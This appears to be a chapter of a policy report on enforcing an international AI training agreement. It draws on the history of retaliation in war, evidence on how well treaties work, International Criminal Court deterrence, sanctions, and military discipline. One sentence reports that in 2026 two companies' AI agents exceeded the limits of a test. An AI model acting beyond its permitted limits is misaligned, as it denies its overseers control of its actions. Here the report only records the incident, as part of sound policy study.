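Wallace told Rutgers Today that democracies were half as likely as autocracies to commit the worst kinds of abuse. He attributed this mainly to leaders' fear of what might happen to their own troops, for which voters could blame them, and less to humane values. But Russia and Japan, both autocracies with very different cultures, treated each other's prisoners fairly well when they fought in 1904 and 1905. In 1945, the Western democracies treated German prisoners worse once Germany could no longer retaliate, although they also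 had far more prisoners to feed.

### Why armies held back their gas

The threat of retaliation had its best-known success in the Second World War, when the major armies in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield, even as Germany used it to murder people in death camps. Both sides had large stocks. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first and threatened to answer any German or Japanese use in kind. Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked, but some German experts believed the Allies had it too.

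States used gas on enemies who couldn't retaliate. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical weapons in war, but Italy used mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Japan used gas on a large scale against China but not against the United States, although neither Japan nor the United States had ratified the protocol. In these wars, the enemy's ability to retaliate mattered more than the treaty.

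The protocol itself relied on retaliation. Many states joined on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. *Does One Illegality Merit Another?* explains that this condition in effect turned the protocol into a ban on first use.

Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that the threat of retaliation could not fully explain why Britain and Germany refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War. Each could also retaliate for the bombing of cities and for submarine attacks on merchant ships, yet restraint broke down in both cases. He traced the difference to military culture. The Royal Air Force had built itself around long-range bombing, and German submarine officers saw merchant ships as natural targets. Gas had no comparable place in either country's army.

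Legro's comparison shows that the power to retaliate isn't enough to keep both sides to the rules. But the armies may have disliked gas because in the First World War it had injured a great many soldiers without deciding any campaign. If so, *T* was low, and military culture mostly reflected the armies' memory of that. Submarine warfare was also lopsided, because Germany depended on imports by sea far less than Britain did, so Britain could not do the same damage in return.

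Restraint late in the war is a harder test of the retaliation explanation, because the Allies were winning. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas against Germany, a temptation Morrow's model predicts. They advised against it, partly because Germany might retaliate. Roosevelt reportedly also refused a proposal to use gas on Iwo Jima, where the Japanese garrison could have done little in return. Fear of retaliation does not explain that refusal well, so his public promise or a dislike of gas probably mattered too.

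### Does the law still allow retaliation?

A "belligerent reprisal" is an act that would normally break the laws of war but that a state justifies as a response to an earlier breach by its enemy. Modern treaties leave little room for reprisals. The 1949 Geneva Conventions bind their members "in all circumstances", and the ICRC says the law always prohibits reprisals against a long list of targets, including prisoners, the wounded, civilians and cultural property. Where a reprisal is still lawful, the state must be trying to make its enemy comply, and it must try other means first, respond in proportion and stop when the enemy returns to the rules.

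Some governments do not accept all the bans on reprisals. When Britain ratified the first 1977 protocol, it reserved a right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians. The United States never ratified the protocol, so it is bound by the protocol's bans on reprisals only where they have become customary law.

The practical case against reprisals is strong. According to *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, they tend to hurt people who had no part in the original breach and to start a cycle of violations instead of restoring compliance. Japan's treatment of American airmen shows how badly reprisals can fail. A 1942 Japanese law threatened captured bomber crews with death. Colonel Yoshinao Sato later testified that it was meant to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement, but the bombing got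 much worse. On 15 August 1945, after the emperor had broadcast the surrender and killing prisoners could no longer deter attacks, Sato and other officers beheaded 17 American airmen near Fukuoka.

Several scholars think reciprocity still accounts for much of the compliance with the laws of war. Eric Posner has argued that reciprocity can make these laws self-enforcing, unlike human rights treaties, and that limits on reprisals interfere with this. Sean Watts, in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), argues that reciprocity remains part of the law itself. Under what he calls obligational reciprocity, rules apply only between sides that have made parallel legal commitments. Under observational reciprocity, a side may suspend or end its observance of a rule when its enemy breaks it.

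Bryan Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* argues that a state may, as a matter of policy, protect enemy fighters whom the law doesn't require it to protect, in the hope that the enemy will do the same. In his account, the United States gave captured Viet Cong fighters prisoner-of-war status because it was worried about captured Americans. After 2001, the Bush administration refused that status to Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees. These groups held too few Americans for retaliation in kind to do the United States much harm.

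The two cases fit Peeler's argument well, though some of the officials involved had opposed protecting such fighters for most of their public lives, regardless of the risk to American prisoners. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), he stretches reciprocity to include governments that behave well for the sake of their reputation or identity. This makes his argument much harder to test, because if nearly any benefit from obeying the law counts as reciprocity, no evidence could show that reciprocity doesn't matter.

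In *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Francesco Romani makes a different objection to the modern rules. He points out that Russia and Ukraine both spoke of "symmetrical responses" in the spring of 2025, and argues that governments use reprisals for more than enforcement, including to work out what a disputed rule means. This seems plausible, but it is a bad way to settle a disagreement about wording if civilians suffer for it.

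A government can remain bound by a rule after its enemy breaks it, and still obey the rule mainly because it fears retaliation. Even the ICRC's casebook accepts that fear of reprisals may contribute to respect for the law. Much of the dispute is therefore between people describing what the law requires and people describing why governments obey it. But treaty drafters still have to decide whether to ban reprisals, and a ban removes a threat that might have prevented the first breach. A ban seems right for prisoners, because they are defenceless and the cruelty spreads easily. Whether an AI agreement should ban retaliation depends on whom the retaliation would hurt.

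### Resuming AI training as retaliation

When one side breaks a training limit, the obvious response is for the other to resume training. That doesn't require mistreating prisoners, and a treaty could openly allow it, much as the conditions states attached to the 1925 protocol let them reply to gas with gas.

Retaliation deters a violation only if it can come soon enough. If a round in the repeated game is a month, *d* is 0.9 and *T* is 3, then a secret training run that lasted three months would be over before the threat could deter it. The delay includes the time a rival needs to detect the run, which is a technical question, and the time it needs to start a run of its own. To respond quickly, the rival would need to keep chips, staff and plans ready while it was complying.

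A decisive lead would be worse than a delay, because the response might never hurt the violator. Suppose the victim responds after two rounds, but there is a 30% chance that by then the violator is too far ahead for the response to matter. With *T* at 3 and *d* at 0.9, this is just enough to make cheating worthwhile, even if the lead brings no benefit beyond escaping punishment. Nobody knows whether AI will allow such a lead, but deterrence depends more on whether a government believes it will.

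A side also needs the means to retaliate. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China might not be able to match an American breach quickly. In this one respect, an agreement between them could resemble the one between Italy and Ethiopia. The restrictions may be justified for other reasons, but they make it harder for China to trust an American promise.

China could respond in another field, for example by restricting mineral exports. Morrow found no regular pattern of governments answering violations on one issue with violations on another. But his test could have missed individual cases, and trading partners have more options than armies at war.

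Vague wording would cause trouble in an AI agreement too. When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, it argued that the Hague declaration of 1899 banned only projectiles that spread gas, and that its gas had come from cylinders. Britain and France responded with gas anyway. A laboratory could similarly divide one large training run into several smaller ones and argue that none exceeded the agreement's limit.

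Legro's argument, if right, gives a further reason for pessimism about training limits. Leading AI companies have organised themselves around building more capable models, so such a limit would require them to stop doing what they do best. In this respect they resemble Bomber Command, which was organised around bombing, more than an army that had gas shells but did not want to use them.

### Does each side want the other to hold back?

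So far we have assumed that both governments would rather hold back together than race. The table compares this case with one in which both would rather race. The numbers are only illustrations.

| What a government gets if | Both prefer mutual restraint | Both prefer to race |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Both train | −1 | 0.5 |
| It trains alone | 1 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | −3 | −3 |

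In both columns, a government does best by training while its rival holds back. If both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, each loses when the agreement collapses, so the threat to resume training can hold the agreement together. If both prefer a race, resuming training gives the violator the outcome it already preferred to mutual restraint, so the threat doesn't deter violations, however thorough the inspections are.

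Trump's opposition to global AI rules suggests that his government may prefer to race, at least on limits to training. If so, better evidence of the dangers would help an agreement more than a stronger threat of retaliation would.

Intense fear of AI causes the opposite problem. Suppose a government rates the harm from falling behind at 30, the danger from its rival's training run alone at 20, and the danger if both train at 60. Holding back then means a total harm of 50 and retaliating means 60, so the rival can cheat without expecting a response. If the government instead rates falling behind at 60, holding back means a harm of 80 and the threat becomes believable. The threat of retaliation works best between governments that fear the race but fear losing it more.

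Resuming training could also endanger people in countries that had kept the agreement, an objection much like the one to reprisals against civilians. Matching a breach with one training run of similar size would be safer than abandoning the limit. An agreement could borrow the conditions on lawful reprisals and require the victim to give warning, respond in proportion and stop when the violator complies. A warning would give the accused government a chance to explain a false alarm, perhaps through the incident channel between the United States and China.

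Retaliation works better for some AI commitments than for others. A government can easily stop sharing incident reports with a rival that conceals its own, and this will hurt the rival if it finds the reports useful. But skipping safety tests because a rival skipped them mostly endangers a country's own residents, and no government should respond to a rival's reckless use of AI in nuclear weapons by doing the same.

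Retaliation also works less well when an agreement has many members. Chilton noted that Morrow's theory does not easily explain treaties that provide public goods, such as a climate treaty. If one of twenty members breaks a training limit and the other nineteen retaliate by resuming training, they punish one another along with the violator. Retaliation would work better for a limit between the United States and China than for a worldwide one, whose members would need a way to penalise a violator without breaking the limit themselves.

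## Do penalties from outsiders deter violations?

Penalties from outsiders appear to deter some governments, mainly those that depend on other countries for aid, trade or military support. There is little evidence that they deter the strongest states. An AI agreement with many members would need some outside penalty, since retaliation in kind works badly in large groups. A court could convict the officials responsible, or other states could withhold money, goods or access to their markets.

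### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University, spent ten years leading the first systematic attempt to combine the research on whether treaties work. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, by his account in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in *Do International Treaties Work?* (Nautilus). The team published the results, which covered 53 treaties, in 2022.

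A Canadian study found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant effect in the intended direction in the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* lists the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in enemy hands, among them.

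The team also examined four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement mechanisms. Poirier described an enforcement mechanism as one that provides for a specific sanction by a court, committee or other legal authority. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms had better results, and the other three features made no detectable difference. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman concluded that new treaties in these other areas are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" unless they include enforcement.

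If that is right, it is bad news for AI safety. Most current proposals rely on testing, incident reports and independent oversight, and the Paris Call has no penalties.

### The enforcement finding depends on two treaties

According to Yun, 11 of the 53 treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms. These were two of the five environmental treaties and nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties. None of the other 28, which covered human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, had one.

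Outside trade and finance, the team was therefore comparing two environmental treaties that had enforcement mechanisms with 31 treaties that didn't. It had no human rights or security treaty with enforcement to examine, so the advice to add penalties to such treaties is extrapolated from pollution and conservation. Anything else that helped those two treaties, such as a cheap substitute for a banned chemical, would look like a benefit of enforcement. Poirier told Nautilus that the trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, so they don't show that penalties help either.

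Selection could also explain the result. Governments accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply, and they can leave if they are wrong. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997), a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and announced its withdrawal in December 2011.

The averages also call for caution, because an average across very different countries, laws and outcomes is weak evidence about any one treaty. In *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) said in advance that they were willing to pool results across a broad range of all three. The outcomes could include people's health, carbon emissions and the availability of medicines.

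The team compared results by converting them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. This puts effects on torture and tariffs on the same scale, but it mixes the size of an effect with the amount of data. Suppose one treaty reduces abuse by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, and another reduces it by 5%, with a standard error of 1 point. Their Z-statistics are 2 and 5, so the treaty with the smaller benefit gets the higher score. Pooling also can't remove errors that many of the studies share, such as those caused by human rights monitors tending to become stricter over time.

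For the same reasons, the finding on transparency and oversight is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from comparing treaties that have transparency and oversight clauses with treaties that don't. Creamer and Simmons, who linked reporting to less torture, instead compared governments that took part in the same reporting system to different degrees. Both results could be correct if many governments ignore a reporting duty but those that take it seriously improve.

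The team also found that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to have more effect than those with hundreds of signatories, possibly because large negotiations weaken the text. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. This second finding may just repeat the one about trade, since economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties. But together the two findings give some support to starting with a small agreement between the main AI powers instead of the worldwide framework that Guterres wants.

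### Why trade may be a special case

Even the evidence on trade is more mixed than the team's summary suggests. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization, found a positive average effect on trade, but the estimates varied widely in size and some were negative.

Trade treaties have advantages that would be hard to copy. Most members benefit from complying, and exporters quickly notice when a foreign government raises a tariff and complain to their own governments. If a WTO panel finds a breach and the violator doesn't correct it, the injured country may get permission to raise tariffs in return. This is retaliation by one of the parties, and a legal procedure keeps it proportionate.

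The procedure has not withstood opposition from the WTO's strongest member. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges.

### Does the International Criminal Court deter killing?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can prosecute crimes committed since July 2002 on a member state's territory or by a member's nationals, and the UN Security Council can refer other cases to it. The court has no police, so it relies on governments to make arrests.

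Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups. They counted the civilians each side deliberately killed from 1989 to 2011. They expected the court to deter people partly through fear of prosecution and partly through social consequences, such as lost aid or lost support at home.

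The table shows their estimates of how many of every 100 killings would still occur. A court action is a preliminary examination, an investigation or an arrest warrant.

| Change | Killings by governments | Killings by rebels |
|---|---|---|
| The state joins the court | 53 | No detectable change |
| The court takes one more action a year, over three years | 57 | 83 |
| National criminal law moves one step closer to the court's rules | 61 | No detectable change |

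Joining the court made more difference for governments that received more foreign aid, and much less for those that received none. Aid by itself was not reliably associated with less killing. Jo and Simmons concluded that governments dependent on aid are easier to deter because donors can add their own penalty to whatever the court does.

Individual cases suggest that some people consider the risk of prosecution. Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader, reportedly demobilised partly because he feared the International Criminal Court. But Jo and Simmons acknowledged that the court had little effect in Sudan and Libya, even after it indicted people there.

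The estimate for court actions is hard to interpret because Jo and Simmons counted actions worldwide, so every country has the same number in a given year. A regression can't fully separate the effect of this number from the effects of anything else that changed globally at the same time. They controlled for whether the court existed yet and found no strong trend in battle deaths, which helps, but a gradual change in how governments fight could still produce the result.

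The estimate for joining compares different countries, so it avoids this problem but is open to selection bias. Jo and Simmons got similar results from matching, though they accepted that matching does not completely remove that bias. Their source for deaths also leaves out small numbers of killings, and they counted the missing years as zero.

### The studies that disagree

An earlier version of the paper had larger estimates. openDemocracy's *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* criticized that version, calling its methods "shaky" and arguing that any deterrent effect was far smaller than Jo and Simmons claimed. It reported that the working paper estimated a 60% reduction in government killings from joining the court, another 60% reduction from changing national law, and a 30% reduction in rebel killings after court actions. The published figures are 47%, 39% and 17%.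 These effects are still large, but estimates that changed this much between drafts deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

*Conditional Deterrence*, an Emory University thesis, found more violence against civilians in states that joined the court, though troubled states may join because they want help against rebels. It also found less violence where governments received aid from the court's members, which fits Jo and Simmons's result on aid. Both findings are weaker evidence than they would be in a reviewed article. In a conference paper using data from 1989 to 2019, Park, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, argues that arrest warrants can reduce killing by armed groups whose support is already weak, partly because their foreign backers withdraw.

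These studies reach different conclusions about whether membership helps, but each suggests that the court has more effect on people who need something from its supporters. This is believable because a warrant does little harm to someone who never has to travel, borrow or ask for weapons.

### Warrants that nobody carries out

The International Criminal Court issued warrants for Russian President Vladimir Putin in March 2023 and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in November 2024. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member of the court. Putin visited Mongolia in September 2024, and Netanyahu visited Hungary in April 2025. Both hosts were members and had a duty to arrest their guest, but neither did. Mongolia gets most of its fuel from Russia, so arresting Putin would probably have harmed it far more than ignoring the court.

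In March 2025, Philippine police arrested former President Rodrigo Duterte on an International Criminal Court warrant for killings in his campaign against drugs and put him on a plane to The Hague. The Philippines had left the court in 2019, but the judges claimed jurisdiction over earlier crimes. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., would have had little reason to hand over an ally, but Duterte's family had fallen out with him. Such cases may still deter leaders, because they can't be sure who will be in power ten years later.

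Security Council referrals don't bring powerful states before the International Criminal Court, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto one. They can also use the veto to protect their allies. In 2014, Russia and China vetoed the referral of Syria.

The United States has gone further and penalised the court. In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior lawyer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they were sanctioned for pursuing officials whose governments had not consented to the court's jurisdiction (Massoud, *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer*, 2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole court. Rubio promised to continue dismantling it "piece by piece" until it no longer threatened Americans (AFP, *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*, 2026).

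The ICC said that the United States had already sanctioned 13 of its judges and prosecutors, and it asked its 125 member states to help it keep working. AFP's *US sanctions on ICC* (2026) described the new measures as a threat to cripple the court's operations. American sanctions generally forbid American companies to deal with their target, and an international court needs banks and software to operate.

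Rubio's objection would come up in an AI agreement too. The court claims jurisdiction over a non-member's citizens when they commit crimes on a member's territory. An AI body might want to penalise an American developer whose model damaged a power grid in a member state, even if the United States had never joined. The member state would have a reasonable claim, since the damage happened there. But the body would have to withstand the American response, which would be hard if it ran its tests on American cloud services.

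### Pressure from allies and trading partners

Other states can also restrain a warring government without a court. Researchers tested this using Valentino, Huth and Croco's data on wars between states from 1900 to 2003. For each warring state, they calculated what share of its trade was with countries that had ratified the relevant humanitarian treaty, and what share of its allies' military strength belonged to such countries. Warring states killed fewer civilians when these shares were higher.

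This held whether or not the warring state had ratified the treaty. Its own ratification made no significant difference, which fits what Valentino and colleagues had found with the same data. A treaty might therefore protect civilians by changing what outsiders will tolerate from their friends, even if it doesn't change how the warring government behaves.

An alternative explanation is that humane governments choose humane partners. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for whether a state resembled its partners in democracy, European identity and legal system. It also remained when they kept only one randomly chosen side of each war. Still, the main analysis had only 148 observations, and in several versions the results were significant only by a lenient standard. The correlation with partners' ratifications also doesn't show that partners made threats.

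War aims mattered more than either kind of partner. Trading only with ratifying countries, rather than not trading with them at all, was associated with less killing, but this difference was smaller than the increase associated with fighting for expansive aims such as conquest. Outside pressure may be too weak to stop a government that sees killing civilians as part of its purpose.

The researchers found no clear sign that stronger states were less responsive to their partners, which is some evidence against the view that penalties affect only weak states. But they measured strength relative to the enemy, and a state can be much stronger than its enemy while depending on a larger ally for aircraft and ammunition. In May 2024, for instance, President Joe Biden withheld a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs from Israel over its plan to attack Rafah, in Gaza. Israel went ahead with an operation there,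 which American officials described as more limited than the one they had feared. President Trump released the bombs in January 2025.

### Trade and aid with conditions

Some governments write human rights conditions into their trade agreements. Emilie Hafner-Burton found in 2005 that agreements that tied trade benefits to human rights were associated with less repression, while agreements that only declared support for rights were not. The result is encouraging because such conditions give a repressive government a material reason to change, though selection could account for some of the improvement.

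Donors and importers must also be willing to carry out their threats. Richard Nielsen found that donors are more likely to cut aid over repression when the government is not a close political partner and the abuses are in the news. A government that understands this has a reason to make itself useful to its donors, and may find that easier than ending the abuses.

Cambodia shows how a real penalty can fail. In August 2020, the European Union withdrew tariff-free access for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it, citing serious and systematic violations of political rights. The government did not restore those rights, and election officials barred the main opposition party from the 2023 election. Prime Minister Hun Sen could accept higher tariffs on some clothing and travel goods more easily than losing power, and he could also turn to China for investment.

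Research on economic sanctions in general offers little guidance on when they work. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) reports that after almost four decades of empirical work there was still no consensus on which factors matter, or even on the direction of their effects. Counting only the sanctions that governments impose may also understate the effect of threats, because it leaves out governments that gave in before sanctions were imposed.

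### What could other states withhold from an AI violator?

An AI agreement could use stronger economic penalties than a human rights treaty, because developers depend on a supply chain that a few countries control. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

| What states could withhold | Who could withhold it | Main weakness as a penalty |
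|---|---|---|
| New chips and chipmaking machines | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Cloud computing | Governments of countries with large cloud companies, mainly the United States and China | The largest developers have their own data centres |
| Access to markets | European Union, India and other large buyers | Local businesses lose the products |
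| Shared benefits, such as safety research or access to models | The members that provide them | The leading developers need them least |

Cloud companies could cut off a customer within hours, but a ban on new chips might take a year or more to hurt a developer that already has a large stock of them. The ban could still deter a government that cares about its position several years ahead, unless that government expects cheating to give it a decisive lead.

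A threat to withhold chips also works only if the violator would otherwise get them. The expected loss, or the chance of detection times the penalty, has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. Suppose cheating is worth 12 and the chance of detection is 50%. If the government gets a restricted supply of chips worth 10, the expected loss from a cutoff is 5, and the threat fails. If members in good standing got a full supply worth 30, the expected loss would be 15, and the threat would work.

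On this reasoning, American restrictions on chips for China have used up some of the leverage that an agreement would need. Offering to relax the restrictions in exchange for verified compliance would restore it. But more chips would also make a secret training run larger and easier to hide, so the gain from cheating might rise along with the penalty. Access to chips in monitored data centres abroad would be a safer reward than chips that China could install wherever it liked. Smuggling weakens any penalty that involves withholding chips, because a violator that can buy them illegally loses less.

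Control over market access is more useful for deterring companies than governments. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models that break its rules. A developer with customers across Europe has a good deal to lose, and the EU can fine it without persuading the US or Chinese government to prosecute. Such a fine would do little to deter a military laboratory that sells nothing.

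### Who would penalise the United States or China?

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have mostly used their position in the chip supply chain against China, often at American request, though in theory they could seriously damage American AI development by acting together. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch company ASML uses American technology in its machines, which gives Washington legal and commercial leverage over it. It is hard to imagine the Taiwanese government stopping shipments to Nvidia because an American laboratory had exceeded a training limit.

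Europe depends less on the United States than Taiwan does, but its companies rely heavily on American cloud services and its governments on American weapons. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A European government thinking about excluding an American model would expect similar threats. It would bear most of the burden of imposing the penalty, while every country worried about the breach would share the benefit. Each country would therefore prefer that another went first.

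China is more vulnerable to restrictions on advanced chips, but other countries already withhold many of them for reasons unrelated to an AI agreement, so Chinese leaders may conclude that they would face the restrictions whatever they did. Restrictions also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which weakens later threats. Many countries that might join a penalty against China trade heavily with it and would be as reluctant to penalize it as Mongolia was to arrest Putin.

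Penalties could still be worth including for countries that rely on others for chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building very large data centres but depends on American chips to fill them. It is more like the aid-dependent governments in Jo and Simmons's study than like the United States or China. If an American or Chinese company tried to avoid a limit at home by training its model in the Gulf, the threat of losing future chips would give the host government a strong reason to refuse.

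## Can governments control their soldiers, companies and AI agents?

Penalties against a government can't prevent violations by people it doesn't control. Armies have long worked on controlling their soldiers, and clear orders, realistic training and punishment seem to reduce violations. Governments have less control over AI companies than over their soldiers. In 2026, two leading companies failed to keep their own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) within the limits of a test.

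### Why gas is easier to control than rifles

A soldier can't use poison gas until a commander hands it out, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. Morrow thinks this is why states complied best with the rules on gas and worst with the rules on civilians. Bombing and war at sea fall in between, because a pilot or a ship's captain usually makes the decision.

A second pattern in Morrow's draft chapters supports this explanation. States that treated prisoners worse than his model predicted also tended to treat civilians and the wounded worse than predicted. Conduct in bombing, naval warfare and the use of gas was correlated in the same way. We would expect this pattern if the treatment of prisoners, civilians and the wounded depends mostly on soldiers' discipline, while bombing, naval warfare and the use of gas depend mostly on government decisions.

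Lack of control doesn't explain most of the worst violations, though. Morrow attributed violations to soldiers acting on their own in 281 cases and to the state in another 281. The violations were bad enough to count as noncompliance in only 4 of the cases attributed to soldiers, compared with 57 of those attributed to the state. Morrow and Jo may have been more likely to infer an order when the violations were massive, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, a government that wants to break a rule is probably more dangerous than one that can't enforce it.

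Treaties may help armies maintain discipline by giving them a shared text to train on. Morrow scored each pair of enemies on the issues where ordinary soldiers have the most opportunity to break the rules, from 2 (both complied fully) to 8 (neither complied at all). The average was 4.4 when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and 5.1 when neither had.

### When does it pay to discipline an army?

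Morrow also modelled military discipline. An army first decides how closely to watch its soldiers. The soldiers then decide whether to break the rules, and the army punishes those it catches. Both watching and punishing take resources.

In a simple version of this model, soldiers weigh a violation much as governments weigh cheating on a treaty. They obey if the gain is no greater than the chance of getting caught times the punishment. Suppose 100 soldiers would each gain 2 from looting, and the punishment is 10. The army then has to catch at least 20% of looters to deter them. If each looter does 5 worth of damage to the war effort, looting by all 100 costs the army 500. If each percentage point of detection costs 10, deterring them costs 200, which is worth paying. If each point costs 40, deterring them costs 800, and the army does better to ignore the looting.

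Catching 10% of looters would be a waste of effort in this example, because all 100 soldiers would still loot. Soldiers in Morrow's own model differ in how tempted they are, but the result is similar. The army either watches closely enough to deter everyone or doesn't watch at all. An army that never tries a soldier for looting may therefore have excellent discipline, or it may not be enforcing discipline at all.

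Retaliation can change the army's decision. If looting provokes the enemy, so that each looter does 10 units of damage instead of 5, discipline is worth enforcing even when that is harder. In Morrow's data, states appear to respond more strongly to violations by individual soldiers than to violations ordered from above, though the difference is not statistically significant. The reason might be that a response can persuade a government to restrain its troops even when it would not persuade that government to give up a deliberate policy.

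Detection is usually the difficult part. Soldiers don't like to report their comrades, and officers may prefer not to know.

### What keeps soldiers within the rules?

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) studied this question for the ICRC in *The Roots of Behaviour in War*. They reviewed earlier research and re-examined a 1999 survey of about 15,000 civilians and fighters in 15 war zones. They also questioned ICRC staff who teach the laws of war and about 100 current or former fighters in each of four countries (Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo).

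People in every country endorsed the basic rules. Agreement weakened on more specific questions, such as whether it is acceptable to attack civilians who help the enemy. Fighters who knew the rules were not necessarily inclined to follow them. They excused violations by describing themselves as the real victims, by pointing to the enemy's conduct, or by denying the enemy's humanity.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that most people who violate humanitarian law are ordinary people who conform to their group and let a legitimate authority decide what their actions mean. Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded US forces in Iraq, was more pessimistic. In 2004 he recalled a mentor's warning that perhaps 10% of soldiers could be criminals, and that only training, discipline and leadership kept them in line. Both views lead to much the same advice.

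Violations seemed to result more often from tacit permission, or the lack of a clear order against them, than from a direct order. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard therefore recommended training, strict orders and punishment even for lesser offences, because small violations make larger ones easier to accept. They also advised the ICRC to teach the rules as law rather than morality, since fighters can reinterpret a value more easily than a legal prohibition. Their evidence is mostly what people said they believed or would do, so it explains how fighters justify violations better than it shows how many violations punishment prevents.

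Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a later ICRC study, disagreed with the earlier study's preference for law over moral values. It drew on Andrew Bell's research with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. The threat of punishment under military law influenced these soldiers more than the threat under international law, but their comrades' unwritten norms and the army's stated values influenced them more than either. Terry and McQuinn concluded that restraint lasts longer when soldiers see it as part of who they are. Dale Stephens had already criticised the earlier study's preference for law in *Behaviour in war* (2015).

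In one of Bell's experiments, soldiers advised a commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some read that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, some that most of the unit thought it unethical, and some read both. Australian officers became least willing to attack when they read both, and enlisted soldiers changed their views less than officers. In another experiment, the share of their unit that opposed an attack influenced soldiers, but the effect grew little once that share passed half, so an army may not have to convince everyone.

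Loyalty to comrades can also protect offenders. Australia held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its armed forces between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing.

How armies train their soldiers matters too. Instructors at Australia's Royal Military College ran a week-long exercise in which cadets went short of food and sleep, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many cadets went along, and the recordings shocked them afterwards. Terry and McQuinn also cite Bell's finding that American units in Iraq and Afghanistan were less violent towards civilians when their officers had received more intensive training in restraint. The finding held after Bell controlled for the officers' ability as combat leaders, and it is better evidence than a survey because it concerns real conduct. However, officers with more training may have differed from the others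 in ways he couldn't measure.

*Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, a study of US Army cadets and soldiers, found that training can change their preferences, but that it may have to be intensive before they put protecting civilians ahead of protecting their own side.

Leaders sometimes have more control than they admit. When three armed forces fought over the town of Kodok in South Sudan in April 2017, looters stripped the town but left the inside of the hospital alone. The ICRC had padlocked the doors and asked commanders at several levels to spare it. The same approach failed elsewhere, and the commanders probably wanted a hospital in the town so that people would stay, but their fighters evidently could hold back. Terry and McQuinn, borrowing from the political scientist Elisabeth Wood, distinguish violence that leaders order from violence that they merely tolerate. A government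 that tolerates violations can truthfully deny that it ordered them, and it may do the same when an AI company breaks a treaty.

### Did AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

Companies are outside the chain of command, so a government needs laws, inspectors and fines to get the compliance that an officer can get with an order. In 2023 the Biden administration instead obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files of numbers needed to run a copy of the model.

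In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about 76% of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

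The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, which doesn't match the individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

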